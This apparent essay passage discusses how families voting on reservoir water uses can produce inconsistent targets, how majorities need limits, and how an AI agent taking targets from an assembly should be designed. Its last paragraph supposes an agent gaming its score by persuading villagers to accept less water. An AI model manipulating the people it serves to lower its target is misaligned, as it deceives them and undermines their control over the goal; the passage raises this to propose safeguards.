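Each family's plan fits the reservoir. If they vote on each use separately, 50 units wins two to one every time, and the total is 150. An agent given these levels could not meet them all and would have to decide by itself which use to cut. The families should instead vote on complete plans or agree beforehand on what to give up first. A vote on complete plans could still deadlock, since each family prefers its own, so they would also need a rule for breaking ties.

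Majorities can be unjust too. A vote in Bhutan in 1990 might well have gone against the Lhotshampa. Limits set democratically therefore need a voter list that the majority can't shorten and minimum levels that no vote can lower. People outside the village may also have a claim if they drink from the same river.

An AI agent that takes its target levels from an assembly should also have no influence over them beyond supplying facts when people ask. An agent scored on whether it meets a village's water target could raise its score by persuading the village to accept less water, for example by describing the lower target as contentment. A very capable agent might be good at this kind of persuasion. The designer can reduce the incentive by scoring the agent against the level in force when it began the task, and by having someone else present the case for a change.
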